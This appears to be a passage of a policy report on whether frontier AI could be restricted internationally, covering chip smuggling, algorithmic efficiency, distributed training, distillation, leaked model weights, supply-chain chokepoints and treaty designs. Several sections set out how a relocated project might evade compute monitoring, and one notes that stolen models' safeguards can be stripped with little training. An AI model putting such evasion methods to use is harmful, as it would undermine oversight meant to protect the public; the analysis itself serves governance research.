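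The case for the Act is mostly about timing. China can still legally import one of ASML's immersion lithography models for some factories. Each machine adds to the capacity that would let China do without TSMC and the Korean memory makers, and Chinese-made machines are too few and too immature to replace ASML's. The Act's ban on servicing could have an even larger effect, since it would cover the machines China uses to make all its advanced chips today. It is uncertain how quickly those machines would fail without servicing, and Chinese factories have been preparing with independent engineers and grey-market parts.

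Opponents say the MATCH Act would strengthen Chinese toolmakers and weaken ASML, whose profits pay for the next generation of machines. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch members of parliament warned Congress that the Act could undermine the technological advantage Congress wants to protect. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

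The commercial objection is weaker than it was. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 20% in 2026, and ASML is short of capacity. If that shortage includes DUV machines, other customers would buy many of the machines that China no longer could. The argument about Chinese toolmakers is harder to dismiss, because factories that had lost access to both new foreign machines and repairs would have to make Chinese machines work.

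Congress has not passed the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act is also tied to the defence bill, but *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported on 8 December that it might be dropped. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, expects Congress to keep restricting China's access to chip technology, but he called the Act too broad and wanted amendments first. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it.

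Even if Congress passed the Act by the end of 2026, the 150-day period for allies would run until about the end of May 2027. Chinese companies could use those months to stock up on machines and spare parts, as they did with foreign memory chips in 2024.

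## Could a relocated project manage with fewer chips?

China may not make large numbers of advanced chips on its own chipmaking machines until the 2030s. But a project that left the United States might not need that many. Better methods keep lowering the number of chips it takes to train a given model, and running a finished model takes only a few.

### When one model is enough

Each displaced barrel of oil adds a little carbon dioxide and each displaced cigarette adds a little disease, so a cut with 10% leakage prevents roughly 90% of the harm. Some harms from AI are also proportional, so if fewer scammers can use a good model, there will probably be fewer scams. But a government that restricted frontier AI would mostly fear a single model that could help someone kill a great many people, or that nobody could control. One relocated project could defeat the restriction's purpose by building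 such a model.

Suppose, for illustration, that n projects each have an independent chance p of building such a model. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 projects has a 10% chance of building the dangerous model, a restriction that stops 18 of them lowers the risk that at least one succeeds from 88% to 19%. If each has a 50% chance, the same restriction lowers the risk from near certainty to 75%. Stopping nine tenths of the projects therefore helps much less when the model is easy to build. Chip controls are supposed to reduce not only the number of projects but also the remaining projects' chances of success, by leaving them short of hardware.

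The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, seeks to cover every country because it is designed to address this kind of harm. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

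### What the smuggled chips could train

If a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, as Barnett estimates, then Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 would be enough for

660,000 / 100,000 ≈ 7 clusters

660,000 / 10,000 = 66 clusters

A leak of about 3% of the world's AI compute could therefore, in principle, have supplied between 7 and 66 frontier training projects.

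This is too simple, partly because Barnett counts physical chips, whereas H100-equivalents give newer chips extra weight. Epoch AI puts the number of smuggled chips at about 466,000, enough for 5 to 47 clusters. The chips are also scattered. One seller told reporters that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and many other sellers sold only dozens a month. The biggest alleged schemes moved tens of thousands, but it is not publicly known how many of those ended up in one place. A government could order the owners to pool their chips, but a private laboratory would have to outbid the owners.

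The largest clusters have also grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1, Musk's first site in Memphis, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reports a target of around 1.4 million for Colossus 2. All the chips smuggled in two years would supply less than half of that target. But Musk's AI company was already one of the world's leading developers at the end of 2025, when it had only 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in total, about as many as the smugglers had moved.

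A project with fewer chips can also train for longer. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ calculations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An H100 running at half its rated 8-bit speed does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about four months, and 1,000 would need more than three years. Nobody in a race would wait that long, but a project might if its competitors had stopped.

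### How better methods save chips

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. It includes new model designs and training techniques, and researchers usually count better training data too. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a capability that takes N chips today will take

N / gᵗ

chips after t years, assuming the same kind of chip and a training run of the same length. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table starts with a model that takes 100,000 chips. Its last column uses the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

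| Yearly reduction | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 8 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | fewer than 1 | 2.1 |

Governments would have most of a decade at the slowest rate, and about two years at the fastest, before anyone could train today's frontier model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. More effort against smuggling would not make up for that difference, because a government cannot find every group of 16 chips.

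### Why the estimates range so widely

Several estimates are close to the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: the required compute halves every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), Amodei guesses about 4 times a year, and a study of prices found about 3 times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on a set of benchmarks. For each score, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and measured how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average across the scores was a factor of about 60 per year, and the median was 16.

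The results for individual scores ranged from about a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold reduction a year. One commenter argued that a method with such a wide spread was unreliable, and that newer models look more efficient than they are because developers tune them to do well on benchmarks. Scher expects about a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The two disagree less than it seems, since the commenter's forecast for one DeepSeek model implied a 13-fold reduction in a year.

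Other estimates are also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability directly and found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 each year, with a median of around 10, but called the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also estimates a factor of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. All these estimates rest on few data points, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

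The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The lower estimates mostly describe improvements in pre-training. Catch-up is probably faster because latecomers know that the goal is achievable, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model.

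The catch-up rate applies to a relocated project that only aims to match a model from before the restriction. A project trying to go beyond a frontier that has stopped advancing has nobody to copy, so the slower rates are probably more accurate.

### The jump in OpenAI's loss data

Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI compared 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code.

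METR fitted two straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not show a sevenfold increase in g, because loss falls when a developer uses more chips as well as when it finds better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put its waiting chips to use. If so, part of the jump is OpenAI catching up with what it could have done earlier.

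The data has other weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during the period, which may have affected the scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from post-training, which this measure leaves out. Anthropic's chief science officer made the same point about reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, when the company published its own loss curve in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

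The cause of the jump matters more for relocation than its size. If better methods caused it, a small project that learned them could reach today's capabilities sooner, but if more chips caused it, that is evidence that a project with few chips would be left behind. Whatever the cause, AI is doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, which is a reason to expect methods to improve faster.

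### Do small projects gain as much?

The table divides the number of chips by the same factor every year, however few are left. That may be wrong, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones.

One study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time, such as better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights), and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Most removals less than doubled it. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a total efficiency gain of almost 22 times, but the improvements together produced a gain of only about 8 times.

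The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. This advantage kept growing with the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2023, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

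They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. If so, the most alarming entries in the table are the least reliable. A tenfold gain that a company measures on 100,000 chips may be much smaller on 100, so the number of chips needed could take far longer than a year to fall from 100 to 10.

This conclusion depends on extrapolating from experiments that used fewer than 10¹⁸ calculations to 10²³, as Epoch AI points out. The experiments also largely left out training data and post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent progress. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The differences in design between the two seem too small to explain that. A good dataset is easy to copy, so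 a small project could benefit from it without a large cluster.

### Old capabilities get cheap

The best-known reply to worries about algorithmic progress is *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown. It argues that a better method lets more developers reach a given capability, but also lets every developer do more with the chips it has. Developers with the most chips can therefore stay ahead, and they usually discover a new capability before anyone else has the resources to reach it.

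The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the leaders gain as much annually as they would from 15 times the compute with unchanged methods. A project with a fixed cluster gains only the threefold improvement, so its models keep getting better but fall further behind.

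Staying ahead has some value for safety because the leaders learn what a new capability can do while few others have it. They can use that time, for instance, to fix software that the new models can break into or to improve screening for dangerous biological orders.

But the reply fails if a fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself. A model that can help an amateur cause an epidemic does not become harmless because somebody else has a better one. The lag before a smaller project reaches a given level is easy to calculate. If it has 1/k as many chips as the leader needed, it has to wait until methods have improved by a factor of k:

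t = ln k / ln g

With a hundredth of the chips, that takes 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 2 years if it improves 10-fold and 1.1 years if it improves 60-fold. Giving the leader more chips doesn't change these times.

The reply also assumes that the leaders keep advancing, which a restriction would stop or slow. The relocated project would then lose some help, because the leading companies do much of the research that makes training more efficient. The draft treaty would also restrict that research, partly to keep its compute limits from becoming useless. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would already cover runs well below the present frontier. As methods improved, governments would have to lower both limits.

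### Training across many sites

A project with enough chips in total may not have them in one place. Developers normally keep chips close together because they exchange data constantly during training. Distributed training reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that let eight groups of chips train a small model while exchanging data 500 times less often than usual, with little effect on the model's quality.

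Large companies already train across several of their own data centres, but each site is large, so the training is not much harder to detect. The worry is training spread across many small sites connected by the ordinary internet.

In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the sites were in the United States. In early 2026 a group of developers trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, with participants who joined over the internet. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations for each of a model's weights and each piece of text in its training data. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion pieces of text, so its training took roughly

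6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

calculations. That is about 200 times less than the 10²⁶ of the largest runs. INTELLECT-1 was smaller again, by a factor of about eight.

Distributed training works, but nobody has publicly shown it working at the frontier. The loss of efficiency is tolerable if secrecy matters more than speed. Memory is a harder limit, because in the simplest version each site has to hold the whole model, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight during training. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, enough for a model with about 80 billion weights, whereas the largest open-weight models have around a trillion. A project can divide a model among sites, but the sites then have to exchange data far more often.

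The number of sites is a problem too. A group of 16 H100s running at half its rated speed does about 5 × 10²³ calculations in a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 200 such groups a year. A state could probably run that many sites within its own borders. A private laboratory would have to keep all 200 supplied and running while foreign intelligence agencies looked for them.

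Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. A competent opponent might disguise the traffic, and a lower size limit would burden many harmless users. Barnett also notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed training. A relocated project could use those results even if a treaty later stopped the research.

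### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is a way to reach an existing capability with less compute. A developer collects answers from a strong model, the "teacher", and trains another model to imitate them. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. But the teacher had to be trained first, so training both models took slightly more compute than training the teacher alone.

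A 2025 experiment called s1, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, shows how little compute the final step of training can take. They further trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions, with worked answers from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The result beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, on some competition mathematics. Most of the ability was already in Alibaba's model, which had taken far more compute to train, and competition mathematics is a narrow test. But a project that starts with a good open-weight model and has access to a better one can skip most of the compute-intensive work.

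Distillation makes the catch-up rate hard to interpret. If much of the apparent progress came from imitation, progress would slow once there were no newer models to imitate. A relocated project could use distillation to get close to the last frontier model released before a restriction, but it would need something else to go much further. The imitated model's ability is not a strict limit, though, because strong models can produce practice problems and check each other's answers.

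Companies can also make distillation harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, limiting how many questions a customer may ask and closing suspicious accounts. These measures have slowed at least one Chinese developer, Z.AI. But a project can still learn from an open-weight model it runs on its own chips, or from answers other people have published.

### Running a model that somebody else trained

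A relocated project may not need to train anything. If a developer has released the weights of a capable model, the project can download them, and if not, it may be able to steal them.

Unlike oil or tobacco, a model's weights can be copied for a thousand customers while the original owner keeps them. An oil smuggler needs another tanker of oil for the next customer, and that oil has to be produced. In the leakage formula, L = sε / (sε + η), copying amounts to an almost infinite supply elasticity ε, so leakage approaches 100% however small the outsiders' share s is at first. Once a model has leaked, only the chips to run it remain scarce.

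Running an existing model does not take many chips. Four of Nvidia's B300s have enough fast memory for one of the largest open-weight models, with a little room left for its working data. Together they count as roughly 10 H100-equivalents, which is below the draft treaty's limit of 16. The treaty allows people to keep running existing models, on the view that none of them is dangerous enough to justify a ban. If that view were wrong, governments would have to find and monitor clusters far smaller than those used for training.

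A government also could not undo the release. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model's weights an unsolved problem. Even an unpublished model exists in many copies, because developers spread it over thousands of chips during training and regularly save its state. A company could delete every copy it knew about and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government.

Stealing a model is harder than downloading one, since leading companies guard their best models, but a thief has to succeed only once. Whoever obtains the model can also change it. Removing its safeguards or teaching it a narrow new skill takes very little further training, so the original developer's precautions may offer little protection after a leak.

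Still, a few chips can run only a few copies of a model at limited speed, so their owner may get worse answers from a reasoning model or wait longer for good ones. Chip controls could still limit the danger from a stolen model that can speed up AI research, because it would need a large cluster to do much harm. A few chips might be enough for a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, since it would need to serve only one user.

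## Would the states that control the chips act together?

Running a stolen model takes so few chips that no government could withhold them. Training a new frontier model still takes thousands, and the few governments that control the supply could refuse to provide them. But they would all have to agree, and most of them earn money from every sale.

### The smallest group that could refuse

A laboratory that moved to a compute haven would need logic chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a group of states that completely controlled any one of these could cut it off.

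| State | What it could refuse | When a haven would feel it | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced logic chips and packaging | Within months | Samsung and Intel, in part |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Within months | Micron in the US, CXMT in China |
| United States | Chip designs, design software, some memory and many tools | Within months | Huawei, for designs |
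| Netherlands | EUV machines and most immersion DUV machines | After years | Nobody for EUV, Nikon for DUV |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasters for EUV machines | After years | Nobody at present |
| Japan | Wafer-coating machines, light-sensitive chemicals and masks | Only if it had its own factories | Few others |

Taiwan comes closest to being able to cut off a haven's chip supply alone. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC's packaging has no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. The United States and South Korea could do it together, because all three established makers of high-bandwidth memory are headquartered in those two countries. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan have less power over a haven that buys finished chips. They could keep it from building factories, but to cut off its purchases they would have to withhold machines or chemicals from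 TSMC, which would hurt every other buyer too.

Chipmaking in stages also makes an embargo harder to break. Suppose three governments decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of agreeing to sell to the haven. If each controls a whole stage of chipmaking, the haven needs all three, and its chance of getting chips is

0.3³ ≈ 3%

If the three governments export oil instead, the haven needs only one willing seller, and its chance is

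1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A chip embargo holds as long as every supplier at one stage of production refuses to sell, whereas a single defector can break an oil embargo. But the governments would not decide independently, because they all pay close attention to the United States. If the United States approved of a haven, as it has approved of large chip sales to the Gulf, the others would have little reason to refuse to supply it.

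These states could probably keep frontier chips out of most countries, but not out of China. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, its own chipmakers, and laboratories that are only months behind the leaders. It might also be selling chips to other countries by the 2030s. Denying chips to a haven therefore requires the United States and one or two allies to act together, but a global limit on frontier AI also requires China's cooperation.

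### Why hubs give states power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a few states gained this kind of power. International business tends to run through a few hubs, because new banks join the payment network that other banks already use, and the busiest firms learn fastest, which attracts more customers. These hubs aren't designed as weapons, but a government with legal authority over one can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

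One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after the September 2001 attacks. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. The United States could watch much of the internet's traffic because it passed through American companies, but it had no comparable way to make those companies shut other countries out. When several countries share the hubs, their governments have to coordinate. Some markets have no hubs. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example, because it has too many suppliers for a single point of control.

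Advanced chips fit Farrell and Newman's theory well. TSMC and ASML gained their positions partly through the kind of learning the theory describes, and the foreign direct product rule gives the United States a legal tool for using those positions. A government could also use order books at Nvidia and TSMC to see who is accumulating chips. But a chip embargo works more slowly than a financial one, because a laboratory that loses its supplier keeps the chips it has, whereas a bank that loses access to SWIFT has trouble sending money the next day.

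Farrell and Newman expect states to build alternatives if they fear being cut off. When the United States barred the Chinese company ZTE from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Losing allies would threaten American power even more, since those allies control some of the hubs and could more credibly build others.

### How much leverage ASML gave the Dutch

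From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, asked former senior officials of both governments whether ASML had given the Dutch any leverage in those talks. (Dylan, who signs with a first name only, used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute.)

Some of the record suggests that these states can act together, but slowly. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, partly to show its allies that it would share the cost. It reached an unpublished deal with the Netherlands in January 2023, and the Dutch controls followed in June, but Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping its newest machines to China for months. China accounted for 45% of ASML's immersion machine sales in 2023, up from 26% the year before. The Dutch did not match American rules on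 older models until September 2024.

The former American officials gave a different impression. They could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML at any time, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with allies rather than coerce them. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. The Netherlands could not have withheld EUV machines without wrecking ASML, which needs a light source from San Diego and makes its machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

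The interviews concern only one negotiation, and former officials may prefer to remember themselves as generous rather than afraid. But their account fits the outcome, because the Dutch adopted controls sooner than they would have without American pressure. Dylan concludes that a smaller state has leverage over a larger one only if the larger state cannot replace the smaller state's product, would lose more than the smaller state from a cut-off, and could not force the smaller state to give in by retaliating. Taiwan and South Korea easily meet the first condition, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

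The United States can probably get its allies to act with it against a third country where AI developers might relocate, though with China this took almost two years, and China used the time to stock up. The allies could not do the same to the United States. If American laboratories kept racing ahead, the Dutch government could not realistically use ASML to stop them.

### China's hold on rare earths

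China is in a much stronger position than the Netherlands because of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some are used to make the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and data-centre hardware. China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines about 91% and makes about 94% of the main type of permanent magnet, according to International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026). China's share alone puts the concentration index by country at a minimum of about 8,300 for refining and 8,800 for magnets, compared with about 8,200 for the most advanced logic chips.

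In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. According to Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China’s Supply-Chain Weapon*, it was responding to new American tariffs and to American pressure for much tighter limits on ASML's sales. But China cut supply to almost every country. In October it announced further rules that would have covered foreign-made products with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earth content. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, warned that these rules also endangered semiconductor supply. Like the foreign direct product rule, they would have applied to goods made abroad, such as a German motor with a trace of Chinese metal in its magnets.

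After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, later in October, China suspended that month's rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. The April licences remain in force, and Teer finds that exports of key materials have not returned to their original levels. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House said the results included a Chinese promise to address mineral shortages. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* concludes that Washington had to negotiate for access it used to have.

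Refining rare earths is dirty and difficult, but much easier than building an EUV machine. Other countries could do it if they spent enough, but they are moving slowly. The International Energy Agency estimates that all the production planned outside China will meet well under a fifth of world demand for these magnets by 2035. China's leverage over magnets could therefore last almost as long as ASML's monopoly on EUV.

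In the meantime, China and the United States can each hurt the other. An American government short of Chinese magnets has a reason to loosen its chip controls, which weakens any attempt to deny China chips. The same leverage could help a joint agreement survive, because each country could punish the other for cheating without using force.

### Stopping others is easier than stopping yourself

The main difficulty is that the states with the most power over chips also host or supply the leading developers. The five largest frontier developers are all American. If the United States wanted to restrict them, it could pass a law and would not need a chokepoint. Control of chips would matter afterwards, to keep developers in other countries from taking their place.

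That order is politically awkward. Today's chip controls let American companies stay ahead while others go without the chips. A restriction at home would require the United States to give up its own lead and still refuse profitable sales abroad. Governments already struggle to refuse such sales. Washington approved H200 sales to China, and Dutch members of parliament have lobbied against the MATCH Act to protect ASML.

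However, restricted companies might help support a ban on sales. A laboratory that could no longer train its next model would not want a rival in a haven to train one, so its lobbyists would oppose Nvidia's. A government that had accepted the losses from restricting its own industry would also have more reason to stop free riders than it does now.

### Belfield's plan: chips for countries that follow the rules

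Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge relies on this interest in stopping free riders. His paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national rules for frontier training. An International AI Agency would then turn those rules into common safeguards and check that countries followed them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency by barring members from exporting large numbers of the best AI chips to countries that did not comply. This restriction is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards.

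The Secure Chips Agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.
2. Whoever last held a chip, according to the registry, answers for it if it disappears. Inspectors audit suppliers and data centres at random.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip might have to answer a coded signal quickly enough to prove it is near its declared location, or slow down unless it keeps receiving permission to run.
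4. Members stop selling to countries outside the agency's safeguards.

The third-phase controls would let exporters keep some power over buyers after a sale. Without them, a buyer could comply until its data centres were full and then ignore the rules.

Belfield expects members to refuse to supply a compute haven because a haven would undercut their security, regulations and companies. A country that refused to join would lose access to new chips but could regain it by complying. The agreement has no provision for attacking such a country or taking the chips it already has. Belfield reasons that stockpiles soon become outdated, but they would stay useful for much longer during a halt.

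The AI supply chain has fewer suppliers than the nuclear one, which favours Belfield's plan. But nuclear exports are a small trade, whereas AI chips are the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, so refusing customers would mean giving up more revenue. The NPT also shows that even a successful regime may not stop every state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too.

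Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies than with China, given the hostility between the two countries, China's objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such a group could deal with a small haven but could not halt AI worldwide.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes China in the coalition from the start. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it to halt, possibly for decades, the development of AI that could destroy humanity. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would make the main decisions by consensus, and a technical body would run the system day to day.

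The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³, because nobody can recall the open-weight models already in circulation. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developers used only methods on an approved list.

To enforce this, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site that inspectors could monitor. A cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would track new chips from the memory and logic factories to their installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already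 does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

A country that refused to join could not import AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members might also stop renting it computing power. If it still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it gave up its large clusters and chip factories or made them unusable.

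The weakest part of the design may be that either of its two leaders, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own territory. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. Each leader would still have its own intelligence services and all the technical body's data, so it might well discover a violation by the other, but it could not use the formal process to force an inspection.

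Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international control of AI, including this one. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only two restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Most focus on preventing cheating at declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, because satellites reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit is more than 600 times lower. Chokepoints help to track new chips but not to locate existing ones.

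### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, warns that such a regime could become impossible by the time governments wanted it. Better training methods, leaked models or chips in unknown hands could each defeat it. Governments might also undermine it themselves by stockpiling chips before an expected ban and refusing to let inspectors into military data centres. Each government would then have to assume that its rivals were hiding something.

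Diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few countries that refused to cooperate. But Barnett thinks a global limit could become infeasible if enough untracked chips had already reached them. The number of untracked chips matters more here than their share of the world total.

Barnett considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, because leaders can change their minds. But chips that have spread widely are difficult to recover, and the release of a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. Governments could therefore decide to cooperate only after cooperation has stopped being useful, and nobody knows when that would be.

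Because of that uncertainty, Barnett recommends that governments find out now where the chips are, require tamper-resistant location checks on new ones, and let small buyers rent computing power rather than own the hardware. Barnett also recommends selling chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. These measures would not halt AI, but each would be useful even to a government that only wanted to enforce its export controls.

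### Objections to a regime built on chips

A regime like this would give a few governments great power over everyone else's computing. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could veto the technical body's decisions and amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The regime's data on researchers, training runs and data centres would also be valuable to an authoritarian government. Scher and his colleagues reply that a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people with far more power than any inspector. This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely soon, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is remote, because the treaty would concentrate power now to prevent something that may never happen.

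Poorer countries have a related complaint. Critics of the NPT have long called it unfair because it lets some states keep a dangerous technology and denies it to the rest, and Belfield expects similar criticism of his agreement. He replies that it would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and would offer a way to obtain them, which the export controls on China do not. But to qualify, a country would need a working regulator and inspectors, which rich countries could set up more easily. The NPT promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a chip agreement would probably need a comparable offer, such as cheap access to computing power at monitored sites.

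Inspections would worry both companies and armies. In the 1990s American drug companies helped defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their trade secrets, and AI laboratories guard theirs at least as closely. Supporters of inspections point to the first START treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. But counting missiles is easier than classifying computations. Chips that could securely report their own use might spare companies many visits, but Scher and his colleagues estimate that the best versions are two to five years away.

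The risk of war is the hardest objection to answer. The draft treaty would forbid members to treat a justified strike as aggression, but countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. Scher and his colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons, however, and a strike on Russia, or on China if it had left the treaty, could start a nuclear war. Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own laboratories would also be willing to enforce the rules. They might be, but a threat they would carry out only against weak countries would not deter strong ones.

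### Where the talks stand

No government has adopted a plan like these. The draft treaty acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist and suggests starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

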